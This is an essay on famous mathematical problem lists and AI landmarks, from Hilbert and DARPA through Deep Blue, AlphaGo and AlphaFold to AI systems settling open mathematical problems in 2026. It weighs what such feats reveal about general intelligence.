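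Benjamin Mann, an official at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), presented a list of 23 challenges in a 2007 talk (Modha, *Dr. Benjamin Mann's 23 Mathematical Challenges*, 2007). The list mixed problems with topics. DARPA then invited funding proposals "with the goal of dramatically revolutionizing mathematics" (Government Executive, *Contracting for Mathematical Genius*, 2008). *Move over Hilbert, here comes DARPA* (2011) reproduces a warning that proposals offering only incremental improvements would not qualify, and comments that the challenges might take a century or two.

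Three of DARPA's entries told researchers to settle a named conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis is now proved, the Hodge conjecture is open, and the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions appears to be open too. Most of the other entries didn't specify what would count as a solution. One asked whether algebraic geometry could systematically replace linear algebra. The last asked for the fundamental laws of biology, a question Mann expected to stay central for the next hundred years. The Japanese blogger potasiumch (2007), in *DARPAチャレンジに脳科学*, wondered what anyone would write in a proposal for that last entry. A reader commenting on the blog post *Challenges for the Future* (2007) thought the precise entries were no better suited to a grant program, and called it silly to request proposals for major breakthroughs on the Riemann hypothesis.

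### What the lists were for

Most of these lists were meant to direct research. Hilbert ended his with a whole branch of mathematics, the calculus of variations, because he thought his colleagues undervalued it. The Clay institute also wanted public attention. Alain Connes, a Fields medalist on its advisory board, hoped the publicity would counter the "wrong idea" that computers would overtake mathematics.

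Later lists were often aimed at funders. The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences addressed its *23 Mathematical Challenges* to ARIA, a British research funding agency. The list starts with a theory of everything and the Riemann hypothesis. The entry on the theory of everything includes the question of what testable consequences there could be when the relevant physics lies beyond human experiments.

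*The Grand Challenges Discourse* (Kaldewey, 2017) describes how scientists and officials moved from talking about "problems" to talking about "grand challenges". Bill Gates announced a program of grand challenges in global health in January 2003 and said Hilbert had inspired it. Many authors have since credited Hilbert with the idea, although the word "challenge" appears in neither his German text nor the English translation. Kaldewey traces the term to sport and competition. He also describes how the president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science used lists of grand challenges in 2006 to argue for more research spending.

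The new term implied that the goal was within reach. Tom Kalil, a White House adviser, described grand challenges as "ambitious but achievable". Writers in the 1960s and 1970s were more doubtful. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought that the most pressing problems, such as curing cancer or securing lasting peace, might have no solution. In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called social problems "wicked" because you cannot tell when you have solved one, and contrasted them with the "tame" problems of mathematics.

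A place on a list by Hilbert, Smale or the Clay Mathematics Institute is evidence that a problem is important, but very little evidence that solving it requires broad ability, because none of them had a reason to select for that. A test for AGI needs a problem that only general intelligence could solve. That is almost the opposite of what a funder looks for, which is a problem that researchers could solve with more money and attention.

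### Lists made for AI

AI researchers did write some lists as forecasts or targets for machines. Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years in a speech in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He also made the broader claim that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Simon had written the speech with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes it at length.

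As president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Raj Reddy, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out another list in *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (1988). Mani (2021) reviews researchers' progress on the list in *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges* and gives the list's horizon as thirty years.

| Target | List | What happened |
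|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | Both | Achieved in 1997 |
| Important new mathematics | Both | Partial successes earlier; beyond dispute in 2026 |
| Music that critics value | Simon and Newell | No agreed date |
| Most psychological theories expressed as programs, or as statements about programs | Simon and Newell | Psychologists never made this change |
| Translating telephone | Reddy | Mostly achieved by 2021 |
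| Accident-avoiding car | Reddy | Target for road deaths missed |
| Systems that learn from textbooks and by watching people | Reddy | Achieved in part, after an easier test |
| Machines that build copies of themselves | Reddy | Little progress by 2021 |

Chess is the clearest success, but sources date it differently. The abstract of Reddy's 2019 lecture, *Grand Challenges in AI*, dates it to 1996, when Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov but lost the match. Mani dates it to 1997, when Deep Blue won the match and its designers received a prize for the first program to beat a reigning champion.

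Simon's prediction about music was almost true when he made it. He told the audience that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music, and that a competent judge found the result aesthetically interesting. Because there was no rule for choosing the critics, one could date the achievement to almost any year from 1957 to the present.

The self-driving car challenge shows how a target can become easier over time. Reddy originally called for cutting the rate of road deaths by 80–90%. Mani finds that between 1988 and 2018, American road deaths fell by 27% per 100,000 people and by 51% per mile traveled, partly because of airbags, seat belts and less drunk driving. Yet in the lecture slides *Grand Challenges of AI*, Reddy (2019) counts the challenge as decided in 2005, when five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in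 several American cities, but the original target was to reduce deaths among everyone on the roads.

The textbook challenge was also judged by an easier test than the original. In 1988 the goal was a machine that could read a chapter of a first-year college physics book and answer questions about it, or watch a mechanic assemble an appliance and then do the same. By 2019 Reddy counted it as achieved because a system called Aristo had scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams from a science exam for 13- and 14-year-olds. Later language models made the college version easy too, but learning assembly by watching is a separate skill that the exam didn't test. Reddy made the translation goal harder, changing it to translating between any two of the top hundred languages with less than 5% error.

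In 2019, Reddy still listed a major mathematical discovery as unfinished, and two years later Mani found only minor discoveries. Both lists put chess and mathematics side by side, but machines achieved the two goals about 29 years apart. Anyone who expected the rest of either list to follow soon after the 1997 chess result would have been badly wrong. Mani suggests that researchers made the most progress on narrow, well-defined tasks and much less on anything requiring common sense across several fields.

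In a 1998 email exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again. One had come true by then, thirty years late. The mathematician Richard Bellman had answered the speech in 1958 with a letter, *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, which offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." A forecast that something will happen can always come true later, unless someone holds the forecaster to the date.

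### How long conjectures stay open

The research group AI Impacts looked for a base rate for how often mathematicians settle well-known conjectures. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports that the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, with the dates when they were posed and settled, and updated their status in 2020. The group then used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics, to plot the share of conjectures still open after any number of years. For each age, the method takes the conjectures that were still open and calculates the share that stayed open past that age. It then multiplies these shares together to produce the curve. The method includes conjectures that are still unsolved, counting each one up to its current age.

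An exponential curve fits the result closely, with half of all conjectures still open after 117 years. This corresponds to a constant chance of about 0.6% a year that mathematicians will settle any given open conjecture.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, found a somewhat higher rate using a similar source. They took 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, 60 of which had been settled. Their simplest model gives a rate of 1% a year, or a half-life of 69 years. Several other curves fitted about as well, and they concluded that the data were too sparse and the conditions too changeable to say much. The number of new conjectures on their list grew by about 2% a year, roughly in step with the world's population, and presumably the number of mathematicians working on them grew too.

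The bigger weakness is that remembered conjectures aren't a random sample. A conjecture that somebody proves in three years rarely becomes famous enough to get onto a list, which makes the half-life look longer than it is for conjectures in general. Bergal also points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the half-life look shorter. The first bias matters less for landmark problems, because they are famous by definition. But a problem becomes a landmark partly by staying open, so we can't use the curve to predict how long a new conjecture will stay open.

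These rates are also easy to misuse. A 2010 article in *New Scientist* used eighteen solved problems, and no unsolved ones, to estimate a 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. Hisano and Sornette revised this to 41%, which is the chance given by a rate of 1% a year over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. But by 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years. At a constant rate, the chance of a solution in the remaining twelve was about 11%, or a little more allowing for a growing number of mathematicians. P versus NP is still open, which fits 11% better than 41%, though a single outcome is weak evidence.

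The rates fit the modern lists surprisingly well up to 2025. At these rates, mathematicians would have settled three or four of Smale's eighteen problems in the first 27 years, and they fully settled three. They would also have settled one or two of the seven Millennium problems, and they settled one. These aren't independent tests, because the lists overlap with each other and probably with the samples behind the rates.

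At the start of 2026, fifteen of Smale's problems lacked a full solution, and at the old rates mathematicians would have settled one every seven to eleven years. Researchers using AI settled three that year. That is far too many to put down to luck, so the lists are strong evidence that AI changed how fast people can solve famous mathematical problems, but they don't show whether anything similar happened in other kinds of work.

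### Whether age or fame predicted the order

If the chance of a solution is constant over time, as the exponential curves imply, a conjecture that has been open for 150 years is no less likely to be solved next year than one that has been open for twenty, even though its age might suggest that it is harder. Conjectures also haven't been solved in order of age. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures proved since 1960. In order of solution, the first four in its table date from 1902, 1890, 1963 and 1949. Daniel Quillen proved the 1963 conjecture after eight years, before Pierre Deligne proved the one from 1949.

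Experts' sense of difficulty was not a much better guide, at least in the best-known case. Carl Ludwig Siegel, who heard Hilbert lecture around 1920, recalled him ranking three problems. Hilbert hoped to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis himself. He thought the youngest people in the room might live to see Fermat's last theorem proved, but that nobody present would see a proof that 2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Mathematicians proved the three in the opposite order: the statement about 2 raised to the √2 within about ten years, Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s and the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

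If anything, the more famous problems seem to have been solved sooner. Four of Smale's eighteen problems also became Millennium problems, and three of those four are now settled, compared with three of the other fourteen. With so few problems, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so it may mean nothing. But people trying famous problems first would also produce such a gap. In that case, the order in which AI solves problems depends partly on which ones people choose to give it. A forecaster who treats that order as a ranking of difficulty will overestimate what a famous success implies about the obscure problems still open.

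## Landmarks reached by specialised machines, 1976 to 2020

Machines had reached famous goals long before 2026, usually with a program written for that goal alone. Six of these successes, from 1976 to 2020, are old enough that we can compare what people expected from them with what happened next.

### The four-color theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie guessed that four colors are enough for any flat map, if countries that share a border must have different colors. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this with a computer in 1976. Nobody had proposed the problem as a test for machines. Appel and Haken recall that a proof was supposed to show the power of new mathematical theory. Many mathematicians expected an elegant argument once somebody developed the right tools, though others suspected that any proof would be too long to write down.

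The proof starts by supposing that some maps need five colors, and considers the smallest one. Appel and Haken then needed a list of arrangements of countries such that every map contains at least one of them, but the smallest map that needs five colors can't contain any. Such a list proves that no map needs five colors.

Alfred Kempe had tried this in 1879 with four arrangements: a country with two, three, four or five neighbors. Gonthier explains in *Formal Proof* why every map contains one of these. If three countries meet at each corner of a map with F countries, the average number of neighbors is 6 − 12/F, so some country has at most five. Kempe argued that the smallest map needing five colors can't contain any of the four, but his argument was wrong for a country with five neighbors. Appel and Haken's list had about 1,500 larger arrangements. For each one, a computer went through the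 possible colorings of the ring of countries around it, and every extra country in the ring roughly tripled the number of colorings.

The computer calculation for the four color theorem took more than 1,200 hours. *The Four Color Theorem* (2009), a blog post by someone who met Haken in the 1970s, describes him as treating the problem more like an engineering project than a delicate proof. His program could only check arrangements of countries.

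The four-color proof didn't lead to a series of other famous proofs over the next ten years, but the use of computers inside proofs did spread. In 1982, for example, Oscar Lanford used computer arithmetic with guaranteed error bounds to prove conjectures about how chaos begins. The new theory that mathematicians had hoped for never arrived. Robin Thomas, who helped find a simpler proof in the 1990s that still relied on a computer, wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result was "not yet fully understood". Fifty years after the original proof, Cook notes in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* that there is still no proof that lets a reader see why four colors are enough.

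### The Robbins conjecture

Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether all its laws follow from just three. Two of them are that the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" don't matter. The third is:

not(not(x or y) or not(x or not y)) = x

The logician Alfred Tarski worked on the question and gave it to students and visitors. *breakthrough in AI*, a mailing-list post from the time, places it on the fringe between mathematics and mathematical logic. It was too obscure to be a landmark problem, and people made large claims about it only after a machine had solved it. The *New York Times* presented the proof as a flash of reasoning power in December 1996, and the title of the mailing-list post describes it as a breakthrough.

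The program was EQP, which William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune 1996) describes the proof as automatic. EQP started from the given equations and combined them to derive new ones until it reached its target. But earlier researchers had made the target easier by showing that certain other conditions would be enough to settle the question, and EQP proved one of those (Veroff 2002, *Robbins Algebra*).

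McCune also had to limit the search. To combine two equations, the program looks for substitutions that make parts of them match, and there can be a huge number of these when the order of the terms doesn't matter. Hurd (2004), in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, gives the example of matching "x or x or x" with "y or z or u or v", which has 1,044,569 solutions. EQP's shortcut kept only 139 of them, at the risk of missing a proof. McCune started the program on 2 October 1996 and had a proof eight days later.

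According to Hurd, the Robbins proof was the first time a computer had found a checkable proof of a theorem that had defeated mathematicians. The New York Times went further and described the conjectures that computers had proved earlier as easy. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* disputes this, because many of the earlier proofs had been quite difficult. The Robbins proof therefore looks more like gradual progress than a sudden leap.

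EQP was less narrow than Haken's program, since it could work on any problem expressed as equations. Over the next ten years, similar programs answered more questions in abstract algebra but solved no landmark problem. By 2006 researchers were connecting such programs to proof assistants, the forerunners and relatives of Lean, to fill in small steps of proofs that people had planned. This was useful, but a general ability to reason would have produced much more.

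### Chess

People expected far more from chess. Simon and Newell had put it on their 1957 list, but according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts in 1984 still disagreed about whether a computer would ever beat the best human player.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that programs that only played chess would never be able to beat everyone. Programs that could do so might exist one day, he wrote, but "They will be programs of general intelligence", and one might refuse a game because it would rather talk about poetry. He believed this because Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, had persuaded him that experts win by recognizing a position as one of a familiar kind, and that no program would reach the top without this ability to see abstract patterns.

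IBM took up the challenge in 1989 for the publicity a win would bring. Its machine, Deep Blue, used special chips to examine about 200 million positions per second. It scored each position with a formula that engineers and chess masters had tuned by hand, then chose the move that led to the best score it could force. In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½. ChessBase's *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (2026) calls it the first time a machine had beaten a world champion in standard tournament play.

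Kasparov had already been misled by one of Deep Blue's moves. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, published in Time, he describes a game from their first match, in February 1996, in which the machine gave up a pawn for no immediate gain. He thought this "a wonderful and extremely human move." He later learned that the machine had calculated far enough ahead to win the pawn back, so the move was not a real sacrifice.

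Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* after Kasparov beat Deep Blue in their 1996 match. He noted that Deep Blue couldn't say whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one, or what checkmate is. It could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality." Davis argued that Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had stepped back from the game, worked out the program's weaknesses and exploited them. In 1997 that ability was no longer enough to win the match, though Deep Blue still lacked it.

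Deep Blue therefore refuted Hofstadter's prediction, which was in effect a definition by feat.

He accepted this early, but at first he drew a limited lesson. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a *New York Times* story from February 1996, quotes him as saying "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared it to flying without flapping your wings. In his book he had treated chess as a creative activity like music or literature, but now he ranked it below them because he thought they required emotional depth. He said it would be terrible if a computer could create music or literature at an artistic level.

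By 2023 Hofstadter's view had changed much more. In the interview reproduced in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said Deep Blue's victory had given him pause, as had later programs that played Go, translated text and wrote poetry. He said some of his "core beliefs" were collapsing. He had once thought human-level AI was hundreds of years away, but now part of him thought AI might eclipse people in five years, and another part thought it might take twenty.

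In the ten years after 1997, chess programs improved until they could beat world champions on ordinary computers, and Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik in 2006. But IBM could not directly use the search that won at chess to build a machine that could hold a conversation or recognize a chess piece.

### Driving across a desert

In 2004, DARPA offered a million dollars to any team whose driverless vehicle could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The purpose was military, as Congress wanted a third of ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015. No vehicle finished, and the best got a little over seven miles. Five vehicles finished the October 2005 race, which Reddy counted as deciding his own challenge. Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours and took the prize, which had been raised to two million dollars.

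DARPA gave the teams the route as a list of GPS coordinates two hours before the start, so the vehicles didn't have to choose a route across the desert. The hard part was staying on the track and avoiding obstacles. Lasers on Stanley's roof measured the ground nearby, and the software marked which parts were safe to drive on. It then learned what those parts looked like to a camera and searched for similar ground farther ahead, which let the car go faster than the lasers alone would have allowed.

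Stanley couldn't drive in traffic. It didn't need to interpret traffic lights or predict whether a pedestrian was about to cross. DARPA added moving cars and road rules to its 2007 race, which it held on the closed streets of a former air base. Six teams finished.

The desert races contributed mostly people and techniques to later work on driverless cars. In 2009 Google started a driverless car project with engineers from the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. In 2015 one of its cars took a blind man through Austin, Texas, with nobody else on board, but Congress's target for that year was missed. The project, by then a company called Waymo, opened its driverless taxi service to the general public near Phoenix in 2020.

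A forecaster who saw the 2005 race as a sign that driverless cars were coming was right, but could easily have expected them a decade too early. The 2004 race would have made her too pessimistic, since the best distance went from seven miles to the whole course in nineteen months.

### Go

Once computers could beat the best chess players, people looked for a harder game. In the 1996 story on Deep Blue, the forecaster Paul Saffo asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, suggesting either the board game Go or filling in a tax form without getting an audit. The science writer George Johnson took Go more seriously, writing in the *New York Times* in July 1997 that a computer victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was starting to become as good as the real thing. An astrophysicist he quoted thought such a victory might take a hundred years or more.

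Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, and nobody had found a good formula for scoring them, so a program built like Deep Blue would have failed. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to judge positions instead. Its neural networks were trained first on games between strong human players, then on games AlphaGo played against itself. One network suggested moves, another estimated the chance of winning, and a search explored only the most promising lines.

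In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one (Fast Company Middle East, 2026). Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that the win came a decade earlier than many experts had expected. He emphasises the 37th move of the second game, which commentators first thought was a mistake but which later helped AlphaGo win that game.

AlphaGo could only play Go, so Johnson's expectation failed in the same way as Hofstadter's. But unlike Deep Blue, AlphaGo was followed by a more general program. In 2017 DeepMind produced AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi from their rules alone, without the human games used to train AlphaGo. It beat Stockfish, one of the best chess programs of the time.

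ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) describes all modern chess engines as based on AlphaZero. This is too strong, because Stockfish's search is still much closer to Deep Blue's than to AlphaZero's, although it now evaluates positions with a neural network. Deep Blue's method therefore survived, but within chess.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists had tried for about fifty years to predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids, because the shape helps explain what a protein does and how a drug might attach to it. They expected a solution to speed up biology and medicine, and few saw the problem as a test of general intelligence.

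The field had an unusually good way of judging success. Every two years, the CASP competition gives teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its main score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a meter) of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. At CASP14 in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and 87 in the hardest category. The organizers regarded about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

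AlphaFold compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein. A neural network learned to predict a protein's shape from such clues by training on about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over several decades. So the system depended on this earlier human work and on a problem with clear right answers.

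Hassabis writes that this "cracked" the problem, which is true for the final shape of most single chains but not for how a chain folds. AlphaFold 2 was also not designed to predict how several proteins fit together, how a protein moves between shapes, or what a single mutation does to it. Later versions partly addressed these limits, and AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins combine with DNA and small molecules such as drugs.

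AlphaFold has already had a large effect on biology, though ten years have not yet passed. DeepMind has published predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, and Hassabis reports that more than three million researchers use them. He and John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. But Hassabis calls the company's scientific models "highly specialized" and thinks that curing diseases we don't understand will take more general systems. AlphaFold fits Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's lowest level, AI that permanently changes one domain.

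### The feat and the method

None of the six machines was generally intelligent, so none of the six feats would have worked as a definition of AGI. The feats differ as indicators because the machines used different methods. Deep Blue and AlphaGo both beat a champion at a board game, so a forecaster who recorded only the results would have made nearly the same entry for each. But engineers had built knowledge of chess into Deep Blue's scoring formula and chips. AlphaGo's knowledge of Go came mostly from training, so DeepMind could replace Go with something else and train again.

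| System | What it took from AlphaGo | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (2017) | Self-play, learned judgment and search | Wins, draws and losses in three games |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Neither self-play nor game search | Measured protein structures |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | AlphaZero's learning and search | The number of steps needed to multiply two matrices |
| AlphaProof (2024) | AlphaZero's learning and search, with a language model | Whether Lean accepted a proof |

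Hassabis calls AlphaProof AlphaGo's most direct descendant. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, though people translated the problems into Lean for it and some solutions took days. The step from Go to mathematics makes sense because Lean, like a referee in a game, can check automatically and as often as necessary whether an attempt has succeeded.

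Hassabis also traces Gemini, DeepMind's general-purpose model, back to AlphaGo, but the link is looser. He says only that recent versions use "some of the techniques", and he was writing to celebrate AlphaGo's tenth anniversary. The experience of the Chinese company DeepSeek suggests that some techniques carried over better than others. While developing its R1 model, published in January 2025, DeepSeek tried a tree search like AlphaGo's and abandoned it. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practices on problems and learns from whether its answers are right, worked very well.

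So a forecaster should ask what a method needs before it can work on a new problem. AlphaGo's method needed a way to make millions of attempts quickly and an automatic test of each result. Mathematics and programming often provide both, so someone who noticed this in 2017 could have expected faster progress there than in medicine, where a trial can take years. For this reason, Yudkowsky was right to read the AlphaGo paper before deciding how seriously to take the result.

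Watching methods is also difficult, because a company can announce a victory while keeping its method secret, and experts can disagree about how far even a fully described method will transfer. The best evidence of transfer is a second success on a different kind of task with few changes to the method, but waiting for it uses up some lead time. AlphaZero provided such evidence about 21 months after the match in Seoul.

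Important methods can also appear without any famous feat. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, in a paper mainly about machine translation. A forecaster who followed only matches against champions and famous problems would have missed it. AlphaFold 2 later used a version of the transformer's central mechanism.

### The AI effect

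One objection to discounting these landmarks is that critics seem to decide a task never required intelligence as soon as a machine can do it, so no success could convince them. People call this the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote in 1979, in a passage Willison has reposted, that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking."

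The computer scientist Larry Tesler had made the point around 1970. People usually quote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, but in his *CV* he corrects this to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was criticising people who define humanity by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who therefore have to call anything a machine or an animal can do something other than intelligence. Hofstadter cites the remark in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where he also predicted that only a general intelligence could win at chess.

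The objection is right about some critics, but evidence can also justify lowering one's estimate of a feat. McDermott (1997), an AI researcher, wrote *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* just after Kasparov's defeat, a result he had told students was many years off. He agreed that Deep Blue wasn't intelligent, because it was so narrow. It couldn't pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. He rejected the more common argument that it didn't count because it only searched blindly through moves. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, just as the neurons in a brain are not.

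McDermott's good reason is a claim about what the machine can do, so anyone can test it. People had expected a chess champion to have certain other abilities, and the machine lacked them. The bad reason would apply to any machine whatever its abilities, so it doesn't help distinguish a narrow system from a general one. McDermott also used Hofstadter's comparison with flight, but drew the opposite conclusion, that an airplane really does fly even though it doesn't flap its wings.

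Some critics don't count any machine's success as evidence of thinking, so they can dismiss each new one without changing their standard. The philosopher John Searle, who had long argued that computation alone can't produce a mind, compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator and asked whether it worried about its next move. *No Ghost in the Machine*, an essay in The American Scholar, argues that computers do only what we know how to instruct them to do, so their feats show our progress in giving instructions. But if no success would count as evidence of thinking, no failure would count against it either, and the view doesn't help a forecaster predict what machines will be able to do next.

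Suppose someone was 95% sure that chess required general intelligence and, separately, 95% sure that Go did. If her confidence was justified and the two judgments were independent, she had only a 1 in 400 chance of being wrong about both. After two such mistakes, she should trust her sense of what requires general intelligence much less, including when she names a third task. Hofstadter's first revision, in 1996, was too narrow, because he changed his mind about chess but remained just as confident that music and literature were different.

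A fair reason for discounting a specialised machine's achievement can also become outdated. In 1997 it was reasonable to call Deep Blue a machine that could only play a game, and that description of its method still held ten years later. People could say the same about AlphaGo in March 2016. But its successor had mastered two more games by the end of 2017, and another descendant was proving Olympiad theorems by 2024, so it was no longer reasonable to dismiss the approach as a way to play board games.

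## The mathematical problems AI solved in 2026

In 2024 AlphaProof reached Olympiad standard on problems whose answers the examiners already knew. In 2026 AI systems began to settle famous open problems, and most of these systems were general-purpose language models rather than programs built for mathematics.

### May to August

On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the maximum grows barely faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any ε above zero. The model showed that some arrangements have more than n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics and was testing it on "a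 collection of Erdős problems". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the Fields medalist Tim Gowers as saying that the model had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he didn't think any person should get credit for the solution.

Two months later, Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. According to the conjecture, other polynomials can reverse such a map if a certain determinant, which measures how much the map stretches space near each point, is a nonzero constant. A counterexample is easy to check by calculating the determinant and finding two inputs with the same output.

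On August 1, OpenAI published ten more results, in fields from coding theory to quantum complexity. On August 23, Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which means roughly that coordinates made of complex numbers can cover it consistently.

Anthropic's August result was about the Riemann hypothesis. The points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero determine how the prime numbers are distributed, and the hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter for this lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros do, and an unreleased version of Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

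According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, other instances of the model that worked on parts of the task and reviewed each other's work. Sumner's later messages were mostly encouragement. Claude reached the new bound by combining results that several mathematicians had published separately. Two mathematicians at Anthropic then studied the proof, and Claude wrote a version in Lean.

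The result was further from a proof of the hypothesis than the jump in the percentage suggests. Even a share of 100% wouldn't prove it, because there are infinitely many zeros and a vanishingly small share of them could still lie off the line. Anthropic didn't expect the technique to lead to a proof, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the problem was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. The proof came about three months later, by a different method.

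### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. The Millennium problem is to determine whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly in three dimensions must continue to do so, or whether its speed can become infinite at some point. Mathematicians call this a blowup. Real fluids consist of molecules, so a blowup in the equations has no immediate practical consequences.

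People had done much of the groundwork. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, with the strategy. They combined an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a solution that blows up. An outside force pushes the fluid in these examples. The force for each layer was smooth, but the combined force was not, and the Millennium problem allows only a smooth one. The remaining task was to find layers whose forces stay smooth when combined.

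OpenAI chose the problem because of a rumor that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had solved a Millennium problem. They hadn't, but by 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof of blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They had used AI models from several companies, including OpenAI.

OpenAI first set nearly 100 agents to work on the Euler equations, which took about 50 hours. It then put about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, running on a model it had not released. They had a proof after 88 hours, and another model took 17 more to translate it into Lean. The agents exchanged almost five million messages, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimates that the computing cost several million dollars. OpenAI announced the result on 8 September, twelve hours after Buckmaster announced his and Alpöge's results.

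Buckmaster seemed to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from work he and Alpöge had done with its models. According to Scientific American, OpenAI denied his allegations but admits that the rumor prompted its effort. Either way, OpenAI picked a problem that it had reason to think was close to being solved, and two people had already found the main strategy. This makes the result weaker evidence that AI could solve any given famous problem. It is still strong evidence of ability, because the two people who knew the method best had been unable to complete the last step.

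The Lean check confirms the theorem but not the written proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written one. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, in which no outside force acts on the fluid.

### October and November

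OpenAI published its largest batch on 6 October. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, gives no total. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* and Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math* both count 722 papers, while Williams, writing in late November, gives 706 results. The first two reports appeared in the week of the release and agree, so 722 is the better figure for the number of papers. The number of problems matters more for a success rate, and OpenAI sorted the papers into 372 groups, roughly one for each problem.

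*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Lean proofs accompanied 42%, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

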